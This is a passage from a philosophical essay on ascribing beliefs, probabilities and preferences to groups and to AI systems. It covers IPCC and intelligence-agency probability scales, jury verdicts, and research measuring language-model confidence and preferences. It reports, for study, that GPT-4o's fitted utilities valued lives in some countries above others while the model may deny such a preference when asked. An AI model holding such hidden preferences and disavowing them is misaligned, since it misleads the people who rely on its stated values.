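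People can also be wrong about what they share. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Such a mistake can sustain a practice that few people privately favour.

A corporate attitude belongs to a group that is itself an agent, as the pumping board may be, and guides what that group does. The discursive dilemma shows that a corporate attitude to a proposition usually can't depend only on the members' attitudes to that proposition. It may even concern something most members have never considered, as when a state acts on what its intelligence services have found out about a matter new to most of its citizens.

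Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, objects to tying kinds of belief to kinds of group in this way, because philosophers disagree about how to classify groups. He also defends the idea that a group believes something only if at least one of its members does. Many apparent counterexamples are consistent with this idea. He imagines a group of ten that gives two experts' opinions five points each and the other eight members' opinions one point each. If the experts believe *p* and the rest believe not-*p*, the group believes *p* by ten points to eight. Most members disagree with the group's opinion, but the two experts share it. Similarly, when the board voted on its premises and concluded that the basin would overflow, the chair believed that conclusion.

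### Pettigrew's case against ascribing beliefs to groups

Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, thinks List's distinctions do not go far enough. Even when we know a report describes an aggregate belief, we may not know whose opinions it summarises. "Russia believed that Rasputin was evil" is about Russians in general, while "Russia believed that Germany's demands would be mild" may be about a few diplomats at a peace conference. We also may not know how large a majority the report requires, or whether it matters if the others disagree rather than have no opinion.

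We also may not know whether to count members' opinions on a conclusion or on the reasons for it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, 100 testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester is satisfied that the batch passed every test but one, and the exception is different for each tester. Nobody believes the batch is safe, but for each test, 99 of the 100 testers believe the batch passed it. Pettigrew thinks the group believes the batch is safe. In another example, all the scientists in a field accept the same theory, half because they think it simpler than its rival and half because they think it less simple but better at explaining things. Here he counts opinions on the theory itself, because those explain what the field funds and teaches.

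Corporate reports are ambiguous too. Some describe internal states that work as beliefs do, and some describe whatever belief would best explain the group's behaviour. Others report the outcome of a procedure, and Pettigrew thinks such a report can be true of a group that is not an agent at all. His example is a hiring committee whose three members rank four candidates:

| Place | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
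|---|---|---|---|
| First | Agnes | Agnes | Bethany |
| Second | Bethany | Dragan | Dragan |
| Third | Caleb | Caleb | Caleb |
| Last | Dragan | Bethany | Agnes |

After a discussion, the members agree to present Caleb as the best candidate because he is the only one whom nobody ranked last. Pettigrew thinks the committee then believes that Caleb is the best, though no member does. If the official rules required adding up each candidate's ranks and choosing the one with the lowest total, Agnes would win with 6, ahead of Bethany with 7, Dragan with 8 and Caleb with 9. There would then also be a sense in which the committee believed Agnes was the best.

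Caleb would also lose a majority vote against each of the other three candidates. The committee's judgment that he is preferable therefore does not summarise its members' preferences under either method. If we restate that judgment as a preference, the committee has the preference only in the sense that it will offer him the job.

Pettigrew argues that these ambiguities cause harm when people rely on what others tell them. Suppose a newspaper reports that Bangladesh believes an invasion is just, meaning that most senior members of its government believe this. Readers who know little about the country may think the report is about its people and become hostile to Bangladeshis who don't think the invasion is just. If someone says that "the LGBT+ community" believes something, listeners may assume that the community has a procedure for forming its views and treat anyone who claims to speak for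 it as its representative. Pettigrew therefore recommends that we stop ascribing beliefs to groups, at least where misunderstanding is likely, and say exactly what we mean instead.

He accepts that the longer statement may be clumsy, but says a short one is no use if the audience misunderstands it. His argument is convincing for nations and communities. Misunderstanding is less of a problem for a body that publishes its rules for reaching conclusions, because readers can look up what its statements mean. Some of these bodies have also defined their words for probability.

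### The IPCC's two scales

In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, issued guidance that gives its authors two separate scales. The likelihood scale assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence. Under the guidance, authors should not interpret confidence as a probability.

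The IPCC's guidance for its 2007 report defined high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The panel later dropped the numbers, so it no longer translated confidence into probability.

In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC applied both scales to its estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It judged that the figure was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. We can restate the likelihood as the judgment that there is at least a 90% probability that the figure lies in this range. The level of confidence is a further fact about that judgment. Two board members could differ in a similar way if both gave a figure of 65%, but one based it on thirty years of records and the other on a hunch.

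IPCC authors agree on the wording of these statements after discussion and review, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because this is an official procedure, we can ascribe the statements to the IPCC as corporate probability judgments, in Pettigrew's sense. We can't infer from them what an average climate scientist thinks. They also don't justify ascribing a further credence to the IPCC, because it places no bets and builds no sea walls whose height might reveal one. Pettigrew imagines telling a curious friend that the IPCC believes something because 70% of the people involved believe it, but using a stricter standard for a policymaker. When a finding has a published likelihood, we can avoid choosing between standards by quoting the likelihood.

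### Probability words in American intelligence

US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, have their own scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015). On this scale, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95%, and "almost certain" 95–99%. An event with a probability of 60% is therefore "likely" on the agencies' scale but not on the IPCC's.

The two scales also differ in whether their terms overlap. On the IPCC's scale, whatever is very likely is also likely, because the range for "likely" extends to 100%. On the agencies' scale, the ranges meet only at their endpoints, so an event with a probability of 90% is very likely but not likely. Copying the word "likely" from one body's report into the other's could therefore make a true statement false.

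The directive forbids analysts to combine a level of confidence in a judgment with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. A January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election shows why the distinction matters for groups. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that the Russian government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

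The three agencies agreed on the judgment, so the document supports ascribing it to them as a group. It doesn't support ascribing a single level of confidence to the group, because the agencies reported their levels separately. It doesn't support a numerical credence either, because it explains levels of confidence in terms of the quality of the information behind a judgment, and "moderate" and "high" are not numbers that can be averaged.

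### Courts that return only a verdict

A criminal jury usually returns only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each charge, without reasons or probabilities. Pettigrew describes jurors who all believe a defendant is guilty because of evidence the judge has ruled inadmissible. They set that evidence aside, as instructed, and agree on a verdict of not guilty. He says it is then correct to report that the jury believes the defendant is innocent, because the rules for forming a jury's belief lead to that result.

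In *United States v. Watts* (1997), the US Supreme Court repeated that an acquittal doesn't prove innocence and shows only that there was reasonable doubt about guilt. So when a jury returns a verdict of not guilty, we can ascribe to it only the judgment that the admissible evidence did not prove the charge. Jurors who thought the defendant 80% likely to be guilty on that evidence could return this verdict without contradicting themselves.

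A guilty verdict shows what a jury concluded but may show nothing about its reasons. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for first-degree murder even though the jurors did not have to agree on whether the killing was premeditated or took place during a robbery. If half of a jury believed only the first account and the other half only the second, all of them would find the defendant guilty, but neither account would have a majority. We could ascribe to that jury the belief that the defendant was guilty, but no belief about how the crime happened.

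Civil verdicts seem closer to probability judgments, since the claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not. But suppose a claim has two elements, and the jurors think each is 70% probable and the two are independent. The claimant has then proved each element, although the probability of both is only 49%. If the jury decides each element separately and finds for the claimant, its verdict doesn't justify ascribing to it the judgment that the whole claim is more likely true than false.

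### When a group's conduct departs from what it says

Some groups avoid saying what is preferable. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so its findings about how much a measure would reduce warming are not evidence that it prefers the measure. Other groups state their priorities, as Philip Morris and other American tobacco companies did in January 1954 when they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

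Read literally, this is a judgment that protecting health is preferable to making money when the two conflict. In 2006, a US federal court found that Philip Morris and other companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. An observer who translated the statement into a preference and used it to predict the companies' behavior would have been wrong for most of that time. Ascribing a preference for profit would have predicted their behavior much better.

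The deputy stayed by the heater although he judged that checking the basin was preferable, but he reproached himself for it, which is evidence that he meant what he judged. Similarly, a company's public statement is evidence of what it judges only if its own decisions sometimes rest on the same view, for instance if managers have to withdraw a product when it proves harmful. Without such evidence, the statement shows what the company wanted people to think.

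Jennifer Lackey uses an example about Philip Morris to argue against Margaret Gilbert's theory that a group believes whatever its members openly commit themselves to accepting together. As Pettigrew retells it, the company's executives and chief scientists have all seen conclusive evidence that cigarette smoke causes cancer. They agree to adopt the view that it doesn't as the company's view, so that the company can honestly deny the danger. On Gilbert's theory, the company now believes what it says, but it seems obvious that it is lying.

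Pettigrew replies that the company could in some sense acquire the belief by writing suitable rules for itself, but would still be liable for the harm. He compares the company to someone who is about to serve a drink and gets a message warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. The part of the message visible on the screen doesn't show which bottle, and the person pours the drink without opening the message. They don't know the drink is dangerous, but they are to blame for not finding out.

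A group's conduct can also suggest an attitude that it has never stated and none of its members holds. Pettigrew describes a university where nobody believes that women's work is worth less than men's, although its pay scales, promotions and working conditions are what we would expect if the university believed it. The university has this belief if the best explanation of a group's behaviour determines what the group believes, but it may not if a belief has to be an identifiable state that guides the group's actions.

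Suppose the same university has also passed a resolution that equal pay is preferable to unequal pay. Its official procedure supports reporting that it judges equal pay preferable, while its conduct supports reporting that it prefers unequal pay. The two reports are compatible as long as the basis for each is given. Someone who wants to hold the university to its word needs the resolution, while an applicant who wants to know what she will earn needs the pay scales.

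## Ascribing judgments, probabilities and preferences to AI systems

Engineers can often inspect what a machine stores, whereas nobody can look inside a university and find the state that explains its pay scales. Inspection is enough to show whether a simple AI system's attitudes are yes-or-no or graded, but it isn't enough for a language model, because nobody designed a part of the model to store beliefs.

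### Systems whose format is known

Pettit and List use the example of a small robot on a table top that rolls over to any cylinder its camera detects lying on its side and sets it upright. We can ascribe to the robot the belief that a certain cylinder is on its side and the desire that the cylinders stand upright. If its program only classifies each cylinder as "upright" or "on its side", we have no justification for ascribing a credence of 0.7 to it. We also have no justification for ascribing to it the judgment that upright cylinders are preferable, because it pursues its goal without representing that goal as better than another.

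Some people would deny that such a machine has attitudes. List suggests that AI systems with very limited capacities may be advanced tools rather than autonomous agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is a modest sort of agent if it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Both sides can still agree about what the machine stores.

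A classical planner stores a list of sentences, such as "the door is open" and "the box is in room 2". STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, is the best-known early example. Each action has preconditions and effects, so pushing the box into room 3 requires an open door and replaces "the box is in room 2" with "the box is in room 3". The planner searches for a series of actions that leads from its list to its goal. Many planners also treat any sentence missing from the list as false, so they never suspend judgment. An observer could ascribe a credence of 1 to every sentence on the list and predict the same plans, but the planner never weighs outcomes by their probability, so the number would add nothing to a description in terms of yes-or-no judgments.

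Now suppose that the pumping station buys a controller that computes with probabilities. It starts with 0.5 for heavy rain. Its records say that the barometer falls before 84% of nights with heavy rain and before 36% of other nights. When the barometer falls, the controller calculates

(0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.42/0.60 = 0.7.

The controller then compares the expected damage with the cost of pumping, as the engineer did, and leaves the pumps off. The number responds to evidence and guides action just as the engineer's credence does, which justifies ascribing a credence of 0.7 to the controller.

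Storing a number is not enough to make a judgment about probability. The controller represents the proposition that heavy rain will fall and attaches a weight to it, but it has no sentence "heavy rain is 70% probable" that it could accept, reject or use as a premise. Its designers could have used Zynda's alternative scale, with the controller storing 7.3 for heavy rain and 10 for a certainty, then subtracting 1 before weighting each loss. Every weighted loss would then be nine times as large, so the controller would still run the pumps on the same nights.

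A more elaborate controller could have opinions about probability as well. Suppose its memory contains the propositions that heavy rain falls on 70% of nights like this one and that it falls on 20% of them, and it has credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in these propositions. Its credence in heavy rain tonight is then 0.65, like that of the board member who was 90% sure of the radar, but no proposition in its memory contains that figure. A different machine might store the sentence "Pr(heavy rain) = 0.7" and derive consequences from it, while a float switch in the basin controls the pumps. That machine has something like a probability judgment, but we would have no reason to ascribe the matching credence, because the sentence has no effect on the pumps.

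### Four numbers for one question

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve these predictions, but nobody labels any of them as a belief. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to measure how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate three of them with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club* (David Fincher). A fourth uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) classifies such measures by the access to the model they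 require.

Suppose we apply all four to the same model and get these results:

| Measure | What the researcher does | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and reads off the probability of "Yes" | Token probabilities | 0.56, 0.63 or 0.90 |
| Agreement among samples | Asks "Who directed Fight Club?" 100 times and counts the answers | Answers only | 0.95 |
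| Probe | Enters "Fincher directed Fight Club" and applies a trained classifier to the activations | Internal activations | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | Asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" | Answers only | 0.75 |

A model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the credence ascribed to it depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.56, other affirmative tokens such as "yes" and "sure" get 0.07, and "No" and its equivalents get 0.07. Words like "probably" and "unsure" get 0.20, and irrelevant tokens get the remaining 0.10. Keeling and Street consider three rules for calculating a credence from these figures. The first takes the probability of "Yes" alone, which is 0.56. The second adds up all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.63. The third divides that sum by the total for affirmative and negative tokens, which gives 0.63/0.70, or 0.90. Keeling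 and Street reject all three. The third is the most plausible, but it ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and it is unclear how to combine a probability of 0.12 for "probably" with one of 0.56 for "Yes". The figures also change when the question is reworded.

When an answer has more than one token, we must also choose how to combine the tokens' probabilities. If "David" has a probability of 0.90 and "Fincher" then has 0.98, the whole name has a probability of 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Multiplying in this way gives long answers low values, however well the model knows the subject. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, here about 0.94.

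Agreement among samples is the share of answers that give the most frequent director. If 95 of 100 answers give Fincher, the measure is 0.95. If 40 give Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40. The answers themselves contain no probabilities. The 0.40 resembles an aggregate attitude, like the share of a committee that votes for a motion, and treating it as a single agent's degree of confidence requires a further argument.

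A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations for sentences they have already labelled, often as true or false. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). A total of 3.5 gives about 0.97. The labels determine what this number estimates, so a probe trained on sentences labelled true or false estimates whether a sentence is true.

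Stated confidence is the only one of the four that has the form of a probability judgment, because the probability is part of what the model asserts. In the other three cases, the number describes the model or its answers. "I am 75% confident" is about the speaker, whereas "it is 75% likely that Fincher directed it" is about the film, but researchers often treat prompts for the two as interchangeable. The program also draws the stated figure at random, as it does any other text, so a model that answers "75%" on one run may answer "95%" on the next.

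### Whether any of them measures a credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mean it literally. These researchers ascribe credences about films and chemistry, so they can't just be talking about which word comes next. They also want more than useful numbers. Many say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and distinguish this from imitating a person whose confidence is well judged.

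Keeling and Street think such credences may exist, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model can move through a simulated place by text commands and then describe its layout. Credences about the place might best explain this, but the model might also succeed by picking up statistical patterns in language. Probes can tell true sentences from false ones better than chance, which suggests that the model's activations contain information about truth. But that information could belong to a desire whose strength happened to vary with the truth, rather than to a belief. Even a belief-like state might be yes-or-no, with no degree.

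Even if models have credences, the usual measures may not track them. A single stated figure is partly due to chance. Researchers can collect many answers, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses. One setting, temperature, makes the token probabilities more or less even. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at a temperature of 2. Another setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, only "Yes" would remain, so every sample would be "Yes".

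It would be strange if a user could change what a model believes by changing its sampling settings. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, usually 1, with no cut-off on unlikely tokens. They still want an explanation of why the spread of answers at those settings should reflect the model's credences. The difficulty is clear for one-token answers, because their frequencies approach the token probabilities as we take more samples, so sampling gives us no independent evidence.

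Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They point out that we can't pay a language model for a good forecast or count on it to care about winning a bet, so the usual ways of eliciting credences from people don't work. But we can read and change every number in the network. They propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

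- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic or the laws of probability, works for compound sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

No standard is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is too weak, because a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could be just as consistent as one that detected what the model believes.

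Checking whether a model meets the standard of use requires an experiment. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Researchers could alter its activations so that they represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead, it would seem to have been relying on that representation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have run similar experiments using simple true-or-false questions. They also found that activations seem to encode truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

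A representation could meet all four standards without settling whether the model has credences or probability judgments. A probe value of 0.75 for "Fincher directed Fight Club" attaches a degree to a sentence about a film, as a credence does. If the model also judges that this is 75% probable, it should represent "there is a 75% chance that Fincher directed Fight Club" as true, and the same sentence with 40% in place of 75% as false. Researchers would have to test those sentences separately.

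### How well the measures agree

Early results encouraged researchers to rely on the confidence that models state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) recounts that work from 2023 found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But models that were only asked for a percentage tended to be overconfident. Later work on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters found that they stated nearly maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions, whether or not their answers were correct.

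In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and agreement among samples in the same models. They used five versions of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, each with at most 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three testing factual recall and three testing mathematics.

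Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If stated confidence measured something stable, the three formats should rank the questions in much the same order. They had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.6 in advance, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

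The choice between answering and passing also links confidence to action. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. A model with a credence of *x* in its answer therefore has an expected score of *x* − 2(1 − *x*), or 3*x* − 2, if it answers, which is better than passing when *x* is above 2/3. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but they passed on 26.8% of those questions. Someone could still ascribe a credence of 0.9 to them by supposing that they gave more weight to mistakes than the scoring did. But for passing to make sense at that credence, a wrong answer would have to matter more than nine times as much as a right one, and the prompt made it only twice as much. A simpler explanation is that the models did not base the choice on their stated confidence.

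Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to the other two measures, with an overall correlation of 0.086. Agreement among samples matched probe values moderately well in most cases, but Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict whether the samples would disagree, which makes the match less impressive. Some probes may also have responded to the type of question. In 9 of 11 cases, at the earliest layer where a probe worked on factual recall, it did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

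On the 842 questions for which all three measures were available, stated confidence had the smallest calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement among samples. But agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models were right about 28% of the time, and after the researchers calibrated the stated figures, they clustered around that rate. A weather forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated in the same way without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

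There is better evidence that something inside a model produces its stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered activations and blocked the flow of information between parts of a text. They found that a model gathers information about confidence from the tokens of its answer, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a figure. The stored information accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. So the model seems to be reporting an evaluation it made while answering, not inventing a figure when asked.

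This doesn't conflict with Ghosh and colleagues' results, because a stored evaluation can cause the stated figure and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right or whether the model would give it again. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that supports this. In the models they studied, the direction in the network's activations that best predicts correctness is at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence, so a change along one doesn't change the reading along the other.

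### Whether the probabilities are coherent

Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the right answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 passages, each with exactly one of three labels. For example, a passage might support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. For each label on each passage, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

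| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 11.9% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 6.7% |

In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. Someone who inferred yes-or-no judgments from those probabilities would have to say that the model rejected both. The probabilities it stated erred slightly in the other direction. A single set of credences can't err in both directions, so at least one of the two measures distorts whatever it measures. Li and colleagues also found that Jev's violations were about five times as large as the variation between repeated requests. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average,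 although exactly one label applied.

Newer models do well on a harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities that should obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model is shown a news source's track record and gives a 90% probability that the source is careful. It also gives the source's latest claim a 70% probability of being true if the source is careful and 20% if it isn't. By the same sum as in the board member's case, it should then give the claim a 65% probability of being true. Potash put each question in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

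He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement. Answering 70% instead of 65%, for example, is a gap of about 0.23. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The largest was 0.37, for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence.

Potash also reworded some of the questions to find out whether a model was inconsistent or only unsteady. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps varied as much, but around values other than zero, and a persistent gap of about 0.28 remained. We could describe GLM as having roughly coherent opinions that it reports unreliably, but Gemini's opinions, if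 it has any, conflict.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was persistently inconsistent on a few questions, even though they stated every number needed. On the simpler questions of this kind, such as sums based on a table of counts, no model's average gap was above 0.055. This coherence is weak evidence for credences, because any model that can do the sum would be expected to show it. A model that writes out the calculation and arrives at 65% has inferred one probability judgment from others, and may have had no degree of confidence in the claim beforehand.

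Forecasts of real events leave more room for inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share price was to rise or fall by various amounts. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. If these probabilities were betting prices, someone could buy a ticket on each separate range, sell one on the combined range, and make a certain profit of about 0.033. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

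Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs, if it has any. People's probability judgments also change with irrelevant details, and we don't conclude that people have no credences. But we have other grounds for ascribing credences to people, such as what they pay for insurance, while for most language models we have little besides their answers.

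### What models prefer

We can read the pump controller's preferences from the two expected costs it compares, which serve as its utilities. It takes the option with the lower expected cost. Because it only compares the two numbers and acts on the result, it does not judge that leaving the pumps off is preferable. Language models have no such costs for us to read, so researchers study their preferences by asking them to choose between options.

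Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly showed models two possible states of the world and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model picks a new pump over a higher wall 90% of the time when the pump comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. The average is 0.8. The researchers then looked for utilities that would fit hundreds of such averages. In their model, the utility of an option varies around a mean μ with a variance σ², and the probability of choosing the pump over the wall is

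Φ((μ_pump − μ_wall) / √(σ²_pump + σ²_wall)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. An average of 0.8 puts the pump about 0.84 standard deviations above the wall.

They found that larger models chose more decisively, and that their choices fitted a single set of utilities better and rarely formed cycles like those in Condorcet's majority preferences. The utility of a gamble was close to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, as decision theory requires. Probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

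The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, such as lives in Pakistan over lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked outright. If preferences were judgments about what is preferable, the model would judge both that the lives are equally valuable and that they are not. The deputy's preference kept him in his chair by the heater, which is a reason to go by his choice and treat his denial as only talk. That reason doesn't carry over to the model, because its choice and its denial are both short pieces of text with no further effect.

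The design of the test may also produce some of the preferences. If the only permitted answers are "A" and "B", a model has no way to indicate that two outcomes are equally good. If it always picks whichever comes first, averaging its answers across the two orders gives 0.5, and the method records indifference although no single answer expressed it. If it slightly favours one country's name, the method records a difference in the value of lives.

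Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined the cultural values that leading models expressed, both directly and through choices, and found that changing the format of the questions could alter the results considerably. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that four models endorsed with their choices in specific scenarios, and found that a small change in the prompt often reversed the preferred option. Both results are compatible with the finding that large models choose consistently within one format, but a consistent ranking in one format is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do in another.

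Behaviour in a longer task is better evidence, particularly if the model must give something up to get what it prefers. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when they could move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation, with penalties and rewards attached to some options. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. This supports ascribing a preference that shows up in both speech and action. It doesn't show that the preference is a judgment of preferability, since a model could instead have a disposition to choose certain topics and describe that disposition correctly. The model could also be acting out a character whose tastes it has just described.

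### One attitude, several or none

Even if a model had a single credence in each proposition, the four measures could differ, because each could be distorted differently. A tendency to say "no" would lower every token probability, and a tendency to overstate confidence would raise every stated figure. But distortions that affect all questions alike would not change how the questions rank, and in the small models that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the rankings by stated confidence and by agreement among samples were almost unrelated. Together with the evidence that models store a separate evaluation for reporting, this favours several loosely connected states over a single credence. The question is more open for the most capable models, because the tests of their coherence used only stated probabilities.

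Token probabilities in a sense explain everything a model writes, but that doesn't show that the model has no beliefs or desires. A complete account of the cells in the engineer's brain would also explain her votes. By Dennett's test, we can ascribe beliefs and desires to a model if doing so helps us predict more than we could without them, and for long tasks it probably does. It is much less clear that we predict more by adding that the model's credence is 0.75. It can be useful to say that the model thinks that Fincher directed the film even when it isn't useful to ascribe a numerical credence.

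The same caution applies to preferences. There is evidence that models choose consistently within a given format, and that in some models these tendencies carry over to tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that a single ranking underlies everything a model says and does. Instructions can also change what a model appears to want within one conversation, and the next conversation usually starts afresh, so anyone ascribing a preference has to specify the prompt as well as the model.

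Researchers could improve on this by experimenting on activations. They could take a state that seems to encode confidence in an answer, lower it, and see what else changes. If the model then stated a lower figure, gave more varied answers and declined to answer more often when mistakes were heavily penalized, that single state would be functioning as a credence. If only the stated figure fell, the state would be part of how the model produces reports of its confidence, and researchers would have to look elsewhere in the network for whatever guides its choices.
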